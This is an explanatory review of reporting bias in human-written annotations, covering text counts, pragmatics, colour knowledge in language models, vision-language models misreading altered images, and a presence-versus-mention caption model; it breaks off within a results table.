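# Reporting bias in human-written annotations and what it leaves a model free to learn

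## What annotators leave unsaid, and why a model cannot fill the gap by itself

An annotation is any text or label that a person makes and developers use to train a model. Examples include photo captions, tags on a photo-sharing site, class labels such as "cat", records of which of two chatbot answers somebody preferred, written critiques, and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer). During training, the model receives an input, such as a photograph, guesses the annotation, and is corrected slightly towards what the person wrote. After enough rounds it predicts annotations well, but developers usually want a model that is right about the photograph, which is a slightly different goal.

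These two goals differ because people who describe a thing do not list everything that is true of it. They skip what seems obvious, dull or irrelevant. Reporting bias is the resulting gap between how often something is true and how often people say it. The evidence that it affects trained models is strongest for captioned images. Extending the idea to preference judgements and rubrics relies partly on analogy.

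### Murder, breathing and spleens

The usual starting point is *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), a short paper about text, written for researchers who built programs to collect general knowledge by reading. Much of that work relied on the assumption that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. To check this, Gordon and Van Durme looked up words in a Google collection of phrase counts, which covered about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also looked at the output of Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may have eyes".

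| | Count in web text | Times Knext extracted the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |
| his/her/my/your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | 934,721 |
| his/her/my/your spleen | 47,216 | 1,568 |

People on the web wrote "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and in Knext's counts eyes appear about 600 times as often as spleens, though nearly everyone has both. Knext's counts put breathing ahead of murder, at least partly because Knext discards claims about murder that lack a victim. This filter distorts the counts further, on top of the reporting bias already in the text.

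These numbers show that a gap exists, but measuring its size in general would take true frequencies for many kinds of events, and those are mostly unavailable. Gordon and Van Durme found them for transport. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged the plane as a crash. In the web text, phrases for a plane crash were more than twice as common as phrases for a motorcycle crash. The comparison is rough because web pages are not restricted to American crashes in one year, but no plausible correction would account for a discrepancy by a factor in the thousands.

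Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what gets said, which they illustrate with examples but don't test. The more expected a fact is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of a sentence. They mention that a man has one leg, but hardly ever that he has two. But people do report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, so a story about a forest fire includes the number of homes lost but not what happened to the chipmunks. Rare facts also go unreported if they are trivial, like a scratch on somebody's left arm. What gets over-reported varies by genre, for example between sports pages and business pages. And some knowledge is so basic that hardly anyone writes it down, for example that an object can't be in two places at once.

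A model cannot assume that rarely mentioned things are common, because the other hypotheses give reasons besides expectedness for leaving something out. For example, people seldom mention spleens, which everyone has, or scratches on the left arm, which few people have.

The expectedness hypothesis has the best support. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* collected human ratings of how typical each of nearly 5,000 adjective–noun pairs from everyday speech was. Adults talking to adults, parents talking to children, and children themselves mostly used adjectives for atypical features, as in "purple carrot" rather than "orange carrot". Parents of very young children did comment on typical features, as expected if speakers leave out only what they think the listener already knows.

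### Traces of the unstated

What people say can imply facts that nobody states, and Gordon and Van Durme list several ways this happens. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that the speaker expected it to break, so a reader can learn that dropped glasses often do. "The tree had no branches" would be a pointless remark unless trees normally had them.

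Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, turned this into a working method. People rarely write that a house is bigger than its owner, but "Tyler entered his house" implies it. Their system jointly estimated how pairs of objects compare in size, weight, strength, rigidness and speed, and what each verb implies about the things it connects. If texts often describe people throwing basketballs, then whether a person is bigger than a basketball should match whether a thrower is usually bigger than the thing thrown, so evidence about either one helps with the other. On one of its two prediction tasks, the best version got 75% of the held-out cases right, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common answer. In addition to text, the method needed a set of seed judgements from crowd workers.

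Today's large language models are trained on vast amounts of text and have learned a great deal that people rarely spell out. When they fail on something obvious, missing knowledge may not be the reason. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems in which a conspicuous but irrelevant detail, such as a number, distracts from an unstated requirement of the task. The detail often misled the models. Yet in many of the failures the researchers probed further, the model produced the relevant common sense once they dropped the task's original framing. An obvious mistake is therefore weak evidence that the training text lacked the fact, and attributing it to reporting bias requires examining the training data as well.

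An unstated fact also leaves a trace only if some sentence bears on it. For example, a photograph captioned "waiting for the parade" might show a bicycle leaning against a wall behind the crowd. The caption neither presupposes nor denies a bicycle, so it contains no trace of one.

### Why leaving things out is good communication

The caption writer has followed a normal rule of conversation. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity with several maxims. The most relevant here is the maxim of quantity, which holds that speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car: if I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six.

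Grice had doubts about the "no more" half. He thought extra information might merely waste time, and that a separate maxim of relevance might already exclude it. Later experiments partly support him. Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) point out in *When redundancy is useful* that speakers routinely say "the small blue pin" where "the small pin" would do, but they add such detail selectively. In their online game, played by 61 pairs of people, one player had to get the other to pick out one of three food items, some in ordinary colours and some in strange ones. The more typical the item looked, the less often speakers named its colour. Some speakers said just "banana" for a yellow banana even when a second banana of a different colour was in view and they needed the colour to tell the two apart. Speakers always named the colour of a blue banana in the same situation.

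*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) found that people write more sentences that already follow from the context than an ideal Gricean speaker would. The maxim against stating what readers can already infer therefore describes only a loose tendency. A fixed rule can't reliably show what annotators found surprising, because they may mention something they found obvious or omit something they didn't.

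How much information is "required" depends on what the listener wants to know. Linguists call this the question under discussion, meaning the stated or implied question that an utterance answers. *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012) models conversation as a game organised around such questions, in which a remark is relevant only if it addresses the current one. If you send the parade photograph to a friend who has asked "how was the parade?", you will write about the crowd. If the friend had asked "did you ever find my bike?", you would write about the wall. Both captions are true, but they share almost no content.

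People who write captions for a dataset seldom write for a particular reader with a question. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that annotators who don't know the topic or the eventual reader fall back on general principles and common knowledge. In effect, each annotator answers a question that the dataset doesn't record.

### What a listener needs in order to interpret silence

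Human listeners handle all this quite well, and the rational speech act model gives a precise account of how they might. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the model with coloured shapes. In an equivalent example with crockery, there is a blue mug, a blue plate and a green mug on the table, and the speaker wants one of them but may use only one word.

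The model starts from a literal listener, who on hearing "blue" splits belief evenly between the two blue things. The speaker anticipates this and chooses words in proportion to

exp(α × (log P(object | word) − cost of the word)),

where P is the literal listener's belief and α sets how strictly the speaker goes for the best word. With α = 1 and equal costs, a speaker who wants the blue plate says "plate" two times in three, because "plate" identifies it for certain and "blue" only half the time. A speaker who wants the blue mug has no such word and says "blue" or "mug" equally often. A pragmatic listener then reasons backwards. Hearing "blue", this listener gives the mug 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6 and the plate 0.4. The speaker would probably have said "plate" if that was what they wanted.

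The same formula produces reporting bias once the literal listener knows something about the world. Suppose the listener hears "dog" and assigns a probability of 0.99 to four legs and 0.01 to three. If the dog has four legs, adding "four-legged" raises the log-probability of the right picture by about 0.01, too little to justify the extra word. If it has three, adding "three-legged" raises it by about 4.6. A sensible speaker therefore mentions the number of legs only when the dog is missing one.

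To infer the situation from the speaker's words, the listener needs to know which other words the speaker could have used, how much effort those would have taken, what the speaker took for granted, and how common the various situations are. A model in training gets only the photograph and the caption. It could in principle learn something about the caption writers' habits, but ordinary training rewards it only for predicting the words.

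### One thousand photographs

Suppose a developer wants a bicycle detector and has 1,000 captioned photographs. Bicycles appear in 400 of them, and caption writers mention a bicycle for 200 of those. The developer labels each photograph 1 if its caption contains the word "bicycle" and 0 if it doesn't. Here is how three rules would score against those labels.

| Rule | Photographs marked "bicycle" | Agreement with the labels |
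| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect bicycles | 400 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Detect bicycles worth mentioning | 200 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Never report a bicycle | 0 | 800 of 1,000 |

If annotators leave out half the bicycles, a flawless bicycle detector scores no better against their labels than a rule that never reports a bicycle, and the rule that copies the annotators scores best. Testing on new photographs won't reveal the problem if the same sort of people captioned them, because the test labels will have the same omissions. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a mentioned and an unmentioned bicycle, and warns that a classifier trained directly on such labels mimics the annotators' reporting bias. Its remedy is to predict presence and mention separately. An omission rate of one half is severe, but it is roughly what the paper reports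 for the most under-reported object in a large set of captioned everyday photographs.

Statisticians call this set-up learning from positive and unlabelled data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled data*, give the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. The share of examples with a label is the share of true cases multiplied by the fraction of true cases that get a label. For the photographs, where 0.4 have a bicycle and annotators mention half of those, that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. But 0.2 × 1 and 0.8 × 0.25 also equal 0.2, so the labels would look the same if there were 200 bicycles and annotators mentioned all of them, or 800 and they mentioned a quarter. Bekker and Davis therefore call the problem ill-defined, and say that it can be solved only with further assumptions. A classifier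 that treats the label as the truth estimates the chance that an example has a label, as *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states formally.

### Is this underspecification?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. Such models can behave very differently on data from elsewhere. The researchers trained the same system repeatedly, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Scores on the held-out data stayed similar, but behaviour on tests designed to stress the models varied. They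 found this effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

They also separate underspecification from what they call a structural failure, where the labels themselves reward the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. In the table above, the conflict between "detect bicycles" and "detect bicycles worth mentioning" is also structural, because the labels distinguish between the two rules and reward the one the developer didn't want.

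The example becomes a case of underspecification if we remove the 200 photographs in which a bicycle goes unmentioned. That leaves 200 photographs with prominent bicycles, all of them mentioned, and 600 with no bicycle. Both rules now fit all 800 labels. Training may produce either rule, and the developer will find out which when the detector runs on images of a cluttered street.

Even all 1,000 photographs leave open what the model will learn, because more than one rule could describe which bicycles are "worth mentioning". Annotators may mention bicycles that are large, near the middle of the frame, and being ridden. If those features go together in the training photographs, rules based on size, position or riders will fit the labels about equally well, and something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one the model learns. Whichever rule it learns, the problem comes from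 what annotators leave out, because a label of 0 can mean either that there was no bicycle or that the annotator didn't think it worth mentioning.

More captions from the same writers don't resolve the ambiguity. Kamath and colleagues argue this about web-scale caption data in general, because the habits behind the omissions don't change as the dataset grows. A different kind of information does help, and *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) likewise concludes that underspecification in general calls for additional task-specific information. In the bicycle case, a small amount is enough to tell the talkative world from the taciturn one. Somebody could look through a random 100 of the 800 photographs with a 0 and answer "is there a bicycle?" They should find about 25, which implies that about 200 of the 800 contain an unmentioned bicycle and that the mention rate is one half.

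### Noise, mistakes and the choice of photographs

Other defects in training data, such as random label noise, look like reporting bias but need different treatment. If caption writers tossed a coin to decide whether to mention each bicycle, regardless of how it looked, half the bicycles would go unmentioned, but the damage would be mild. Bekker and Davis show that a classifier trained on such labels still ranks examples correctly, and that dividing its outputs by the mention rate gives the right probabilities. Real annotators don't choose at random, and Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the labelled examples may be the more obvious positives. If annotators mention a bicycle with a rider 95% of the time and one at the back of a shed 5% of the time, dividing by a single rate can't correct the probabilities for both.

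Annotator error is a failure of perception or wording, such as overlooking a bicycle or calling it a motorbike. Under reporting bias, the caption is true, and the writer saw the bicycle but judged it not worth mentioning. Asking the writer "is there a bicycle in this picture?" can distinguish the two, because a writer who saw it and left it out will say yes straight away.

The choice of images can bias a dataset before anyone annotates it. If photographers mostly take pictures of bicycles at races, a model will see very few rusty ones, even if every photograph is labeled completely and accurately. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a similar story about Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. In the story, the system concluded that everyone born before 1900 had been famous, because all the people entered from that period were. The error came from the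 choice of people to include, and could have occurred even if every entry was complete and correct.

In real caption sets these defects overlap. If a caption omits a small bicycle behind a crowd, the writer may have seen it and left it out, or may never have noticed it, and the caption is the same either way. Telling the two apart requires asking the writer a second question. An independent list of the objects in the picture can at least establish that the bicycle was there.

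## Typical colours: what language models learn from text that seldom says bananas are yellow

To check text for omissions, researchers need something like official statistics on how often things happen, or people's ratings of what things normally look like, instead of a list of the objects in a photograph. They have used both to test whether a model trained on text that leaves out the obvious still learns it. The small models of 2020 and 2021 mostly did not, but by 2022 models were much larger and had mostly learned typical colours, at least. In more recent tests with pictures, models have made what looks like the opposite mistake, giving the typical answer when the picture shows something else.

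### Breathing and dying, according to BERT

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of murder and breathing on three early language models. BERT and RoBERTa fill in a missing word, and GPT-2 predicts the next one. Shwartz and Choi gave the models unfinished sentences such as "The person is ___", recorded each verb's score from each model, and compared the scores with American statistics on how often people do these things in a lifetime. They ran the same comparison for Google's counts of web phrases.

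The models improved on the phrase counts by giving every action a score above zero, however rarely people write about it. They also came closer to the truth for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but did worse on thinking and breathing. Overall, they were further from real life than the phrase counts were. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions and is zero when they match, was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

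Much of the error came from rare events. The phrase counts already exaggerated how common dying is, and the models scored it even higher. BERT's top suggestion for "The person is ___" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suspect this comes from training on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overrated newsworthy events such as getting arrested or murdered.

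The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a model can predict the next word of a sentence well without accurately estimating how people spend their time. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores aren't frequencies, but point out that people often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

They also tried learning from thwarted expectations, as with the dropped glass that didn't break. On a test that asks which of two outcomes is more plausible, adding such sentences usually made the models worse. One reason was that the models handled negation badly. For example, they treated it as plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. These models therefore gained little from the traces that unstated facts leave in text.

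For colours, Shwartz and Choi took Wikipedia sentences in which a colour word describes a noun, hid the colour, and had the models predict it. The larger BERT model got 56.4% right, and 70.1% after extra training on more than a million such sentences. But the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, whose writers, like other people, seldom mention typical colours. Shwartz and Choi say the answers are therefore biased towards the unusual. In the training sentences, for example, the most common colour for a banana was green. Before the extra training, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa both ranked black first for a tasty banana, and afterwards both ranked green first.

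### Asking people about bananas

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, avoided this problem by asking people directly. Their dataset, CoDa, covers 521 common objects and the 11 basic colour words of English. Crowd workers saw only the name of an object and rated, from 1 to 5, how often it comes in each colour. The researchers converted each set of ratings into shares that add up to one, then averaged the shares over workers. To catch careless answers, they included spinach in every batch and rejected any worker whose ratings gave green a share of less than half.

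The shares are rough. Lemons come out as 73% yellow, which probably reflects the rating scale more than the contents of any fruit bowl. They are good enough to rank colours, though, and to sort the objects into three groups:

- 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots
- 208 with several, such as apples
- 115 that could be any colour, such as shirts

In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears 4.32 times as often as "yellow banana". As with the bicycle labels, we can't tell from the count alone how much of this reflects how common green bananas are and how much reflects how readily people mention their colour. If nine bananas in ten were yellow and the rest green, writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention the colour of a green banana as of a yellow one (4.32 × 9) to produce that ratio.

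CoDa also shows this habit across many objects. In the book corpus, a colour word comes directly before the object's name in about 5.6% of mentions for objects with a single typical colour, 9.7% for those with several, and 20.3% for those that could be any colour. Writers specify the colour of a shirt far more often than the colour of a carrot, as the maxim of quantity predicts.

Paik and colleagues then tested 14 text-only models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, with sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". They compared each model's ranking of the colours with the human ratings and with the phrase counts, on a scale where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement with the phrase counts was about 63 in all three groups, while agreement with the human ratings was between 40 and 43.

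This is fairly good evidence that the models had learned writers' habits along with the facts. The further claim that models amplify the bias is less well supported. Averaged over all the models, the predictions were further from human judgement than the phrase counts were, by about 5% for single-colour objects and about 6% for objects with several colours. But the best version of RoBERTa was slightly closer to human judgement than the phrase counts were in every group.

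To test whether pictures help, the researchers used CLIP, a contrastive model trained to match each image with its own caption among many others. CLIP can't complete sentences, so they took its internal representation of a phrase such as "a photo of an apple" and trained a small network to predict a colour distribution from it. They did the same with the text-only models. They trained these networks on 311 objects and tested them on unseen ones. Agreement with people was 63.9 for CLIP, 54.9 for RoBERTa and 54.0 for GPT-2. CLIP saw no pictures during this test, so any advantage came from its earlier training. That training also used different text and a different objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the images. Images could help because a caption that says only "bananas on a table" still comes with a picture of yellow bananas.

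Colour is an unusually easy case for models that learn from images. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks similar on shoes and on a horse, so a model can learn the colour from shoes and the shape from horses, and then handle the combination even if captions rarely name it. For this reason they set colour aside and concentrate on concepts such as time, which contrastive models still handle poorly when scaled up.

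### What larger models changed

All the text models in these two studies were small by later standards. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) ran CoDa on much bigger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The researchers gave each model the words "It is known that most bananas have the color" and checked which of the 11 colours it rated most likely to come next. In some runs, they first gave the model the usual colours of five other objects as examples. The results below are for single-colour objects, whose colour people agree on most but writers mention least. OpenAI never published the sizes of its models, so the sizes given for them are estimates.

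| Source of the answer | Parameters | Correct, no examples | Correct, five examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase counts in books | – | 43.9% | – |
| RoBERTa | 335 million | 42.9% | – |
| GPT-3 curie | about 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 davinci | about 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM-8B | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM-62B | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

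The table overstates RoBERTa's accuracy because the score comes from Paik and colleagues, who tried ten phrasings and kept the best result for each object. When Liu and colleagues gave RoBERTa the same single phrasing as the other models, its accuracy over all 521 objects fell from 37.6% to 7.3%, slightly worse than guessing. The table may also slightly understate the accuracy of the largest models. Of ten PaLM errors that the researchers picked at random, only calling picnic baskets red was clearly wrong. The other nine were debatable, such as calling mangoes yellow instead of orange.

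Liu and colleagues also checked whether the larger models were simply better at reproducing phrase counts. With five examples, GPT-3's agreement with the counts rose from 42.2 to 51.9 to 57.1 as the model grew, then slipped to 55.9 in the largest version. PaLM's fell from 62.0 to 61.1 to 60.1. Agreement with people kept rising, reaching 62.3 for the largest GPT-3 and 66.2 for the largest PaLM, so the largest models matched human judgement better than they matched the counts.

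The fall is small, and it depends on the worked examples. Without them, agreement with the phrase counts rose with every increase in model size, up to 65.0 for GPT-3 and 66.3 for PaLM, and even the largest models remained closer to the counts than to people. Perhaps the examples made clear that the question was about ordinary colours. If so, the large models had learned both what colour bananas are and what colour people call them, but needed the examples to determine which one to give.

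The counts are a limited measure because they come from books, not from the text that trained these models, and cover phrases of only two or three words. A sentence like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen" is not counted as an instance of "yellow banana", but a model can learn from it. Liu and colleagues concede that the large models may just be better at memorising these longer passages, in which case generalisation would explain less of the result than it seems to.

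They also suggest that the models may have learned what "most" means, since writers who mention an object's odd colour seldom say that most objects of that kind have it. Over all the objects and without examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave the typical colour 55.5% of the time after "most", but only 27.3% after "some", 22.5% after "few" and 14.0% after "no". Rewording the rest of the sentence could also raise or lower the score by around six points.

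Judging by the models' answers, scale did overcome this form of reporting bias, but how it did so is less clear. Reporting bias makes ordinary facts rare in text but seldom removes them altogether, and a larger model trained on more text may learn a fact from fewer mentions. If so, scale would help with facts that people occasionally write down, but not with the bicycle that no caption mentions.

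These results are now old, and researchers have since come to want models to set aside an object's typical colour. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a study of how well language models can put their own internal states into words, treats a firm belief about ordinary colours as a bias. It offers a model the usual and a less usual colour of a product, in both orders, and selects the products for which the model chooses the usual colour either way. It then inserts information about the less usual colour into the model's internal state and tests whether the model reports it.

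### Pumas with five legs

The same change appears more strongly in vision-language models, which handle images and text together. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered one detail in pictures of familiar things, such as animals, logos, flags and chessboards. For example, they added a leg to a puma and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked five models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

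All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. They did worst on animals and on the rows and columns of game boards, getting about 2% right on each. People who saw the altered animals for two seconds got 93.75% right.

The 17.05% average covers different kinds of task. Some are yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing would get half right. Others use grids that the researchers invented, in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. No model could have memorised those grids, yet 43.45% of the answers followed the neighbouring cells. Part of the problem therefore seems to be a general tendency to fill in what the surroundings suggest, whether or not a well-known fact is involved.

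Newer models have done better on some of these tests, but they still score far below people. GPT-5 reached 30.72% on the same benchmark, helped by 84.72% on chess pieces, but scored below 5% on animals. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. In about 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, published in November 2026) used a broader set of strange scenes, including black bananas and burning ice cubes. The best commercial model got about 60%, compared with 96.04% for people.

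Scores vary widely with the subject. In *CounterCount*, models averaged 20% on altered insects and other bugs, and 82% on altered houses. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 15.1% of counting questions right on edited images, down from 93.2% on the originals, but 85.1% on edited industrial images. Models sometimes answer from the image even when it contradicts what is typical. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) describes a model that called a bearskin hat "rainbow" instead of the usual "black", and traces the answer to the oddly coloured parts of the image.

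### Seeing the leg and leaving it out

Vo and colleagues found that a small open model usually failed to report an animal's fifth leg even though the information was present inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its vision component, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model to use. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy. The full model was right about half the time, because it answered "four" for nearly every animal. Even at the last layer of the language model, a classifier could recover the right answer 89.08% of the time.

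Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Before the question, they gave the model examples that mixed ordinary and altered pictures, each with the correct answer. The examples don't change the model, so they can't improve its visual perception. With 16 of them, the largest model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and only 2.9 on ordinary ones. The gain was 18.9 points for animals in the wrong colour. The smaller models gained much less, and even the largest lost 6.3 points when counting the legs of ordinary animals, so the examples partly replaced one error with another.

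Other remedies have had mixed results. When Vo and colleagues supplied one ordinary and one altered example, GPT-4.1's accuracy on animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's stayed below 2%, and its output sometimes questioned whether the labels were right. Telling models to rely only on what is visible added about two percentage points on average. Moondream, a model with just 2 billion parameters, did best on animals, getting 74% of the altered ones right. It marks the position of each item, and the researchers count the marks. A model that has to locate each leg is less able to fall back on the usual number.

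The evidence on model size is mixed too. In both pairs of related open models that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger model gave the familiar answer more often. Alzahrani and colleagues found the reverse in most of the model families they tested. They ran their main tests with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four open models added only 3.8 points.

### From missing the obvious to assuming it

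BERT ranked green first as the colour of bananas, while its successors fail to report the extra leg in a picture of a puma. These errors are roughly opposite, since BERT missed the typical answer and the later models give it even when the picture contradicts it. But the tests are not directly comparable, because the earlier ones used text questions about objects in general and the later ones use questions about a single picture, which BERT could not take as input.

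Reporting bias isn't an obvious cause of the newer errors, either. A model that repeated what people write would tend to report unusual features, because anybody captioning a five-legged puma would surely mention the fifth leg. A simpler explanation is that nearly all pumas have four legs. In ordinary photographs, recognising the animal and recalling its usual number of legs gives the same answer as counting them, and as Wang and colleagues note, such pictures can't show which method a model uses. Both rules fit the data, so the training signal is underspecified in the sense of the previous section, and it would be even if every caption were complete.

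Misreading the question can explain only a small part of the gap. "How many legs does this animal have?" could be a question about the species, so Alzahrani and colleagues removed most of the ambiguity by telling models that some images were altered and to count only what was visible. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) also shows that fairly small models can distinguish the two readings in at least some cases, correctly answering both what colour a blue strawberry is and what colour strawberries usually are.

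Omission may still play some part. People seldom state how many legs an ordinary animal has, so captions probably give a model little training in counting them. This would fit with one *CounterCount* result, in which models gave the usual number for roughly two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22–36% of those with parts added. An extra tail is visible in the picture, whereas a model can fill in a missing leg from memory. But this is speculation, and checking it would require counts from each model's training data, which Wang and colleagues say are unavailable.

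## Objects missing from captions and tags: separating what is present from what is mentioned

Measuring what captions leave out requires photographs with both freely written captions and a separate list of the objects in each picture. COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, has both, and Misra and colleagues used them to measure how often caption writers omit an object. They then trained a model on the captions alone, hoping it would still report the omitted objects. The model beat an ordinary classifier, but it is less clear that it did so by separating presence from mention, because captions alone don't determine whether an unmentioned object is absent or was left out.

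### Five captions and a checklist

The workers who labeled objects had to say whether each photograph contained particular kinds of object, which the caption writers were not asked to do. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes how workers went through groups of objects, such as animals, said whether the photograph contained any, and then marked each kind they found. Eight workers checked each photograph, and a kind counted as present if any of them marked it. Later stages were meant to remove false alarms.

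Misra and colleagues compared the two sets of annotations for 73 kinds of object. They counted an object as mentioned if any of a photograph's five captions named it. People mentioned the most under-reported kind in only about half of the photographs that showed it. A single writer mentions it less often. If the five writers chose independently, each would need to mention the object only 13% of the time for at least one of them to do so half the time. Writers looking at the same picture probably agree more than chance would predict, so the rate for one writer is between 13% and 50%. For many kinds of object, most of the unmentioned examples were small or medium-sized.

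The checklist has gaps too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate 5,000 COCO photographs, which produced 40% more labelled objects. Some of the increase comes from labelling groups one object at a time, but many of the additions were small objects that the original annotators had missed. Experts who checked 600 of the photographs found that the original labels missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones missed 6.1%. Misra and colleagues only needed to know whether a photograph contains a kind of object, so an extra sheep in a labelled flock doesn't affect their results. But a photograph whose only bicycle is tiny may count as having none. Since caption writers also tend to skip small objects, the true omission rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

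### Two questions instead of one

An ordinary classifier trained on captions has one output per word, the probability that a caption contains it. Misra and colleagues split this into two questions: is the thing in the picture, and would people mention it? A photograph either contains the thing or doesn't, so the probability of a mention is the sum over the two cases:

P(mention | image) = P(mention | present, image) × P(present | image) + P(mention | absent, image) × P(absent | image)

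The last line allows for people mentioning things that aren't there, for example by calling a motorbike a bicycle.

A neural network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and two sets of outputs, called heads, are computed from that list. The presence head gives P(present | image) for each word. The relevance head gives four scores per word, one for each combination of present or absent with mentioned or unmentioned. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of all four, which gives four probabilities that add up to one. Dividing the probability of "present and mentioned" by the total for "present" gives P(mention | present, image), and the same step for "absent" gives P(mention | absent, image).

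The four probabilities also imply a probability of presence, but the division cancels it out:

P(mention | present, image) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)),

where s₁ is the score for "present and mentioned" and s₂ the score for "present and unmentioned". The joint softmax therefore guarantees valid probabilities, but it doesn't tie the relevance head's idea of "present" to anything in the picture.

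Training uses the captions as its only labels. The model computes P(mention | image), and training compares this probability with whether the word occurred in the caption, then adjusts both heads and the shared network to reduce the error. Misra and colleagues used the object labels only for analysis and testing.

### What a yellow banana teaches

Suppose a photograph shows yellow bananas, but none of its captions includes the word "yellow". If an ordinary classifier gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, and training pushes the probability down.

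Now suppose the two-part model also puts the presence of yellow at 0.9, but has learned that people mention the colour of yellow bananas only 5% of the time, and say "yellow" 1% of the time when nothing yellow is there. Its probability of a mention is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.046,

and its loss is −ln(1 − 0.046) = 0.047. The derivative of the loss shows how hard training pushes on the presence estimate, and here the push is about 240 times weaker than in the ordinary classifier. The missing word has almost stopped counting against the detector.

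Unlike with bananas, people usually mention the colour of a yellow Vespa. If they do so 80% of the time, a caption that includes "yellow" raises the presence estimate about 26 times as strongly as silence about the bananas' colour lowers it. The presence head therefore learns what yellow looks like mainly from pictures where people mention it. By Bayes' rule, silence about the bananas' colour should lower the probability of yellow only from 0.9 to 0.896, while silence about the Vespa's should lower it to 0.65.

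All this assumes that the model has somehow learned the 5%.

### What the model gained

Misra and colleagues trained on about 80,000 COCO photographs, using the 1,000 most common words in the captions, and on a smaller set from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They scored the models by mean average precision. For each word, the model ranks the test photographs, and the score is 100 if every photograph with that label ranks above every one without it. The ordinary model in the table has the same kind of network but a single output per word.

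| Test | Ordinary model | Two-part model, mention output | Two-part model, presence output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 caption words, scored against captions | 34.0 | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| 73 kinds of object, scored against object labels | 63.7 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 Flickr tags, scored against tags | 5.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

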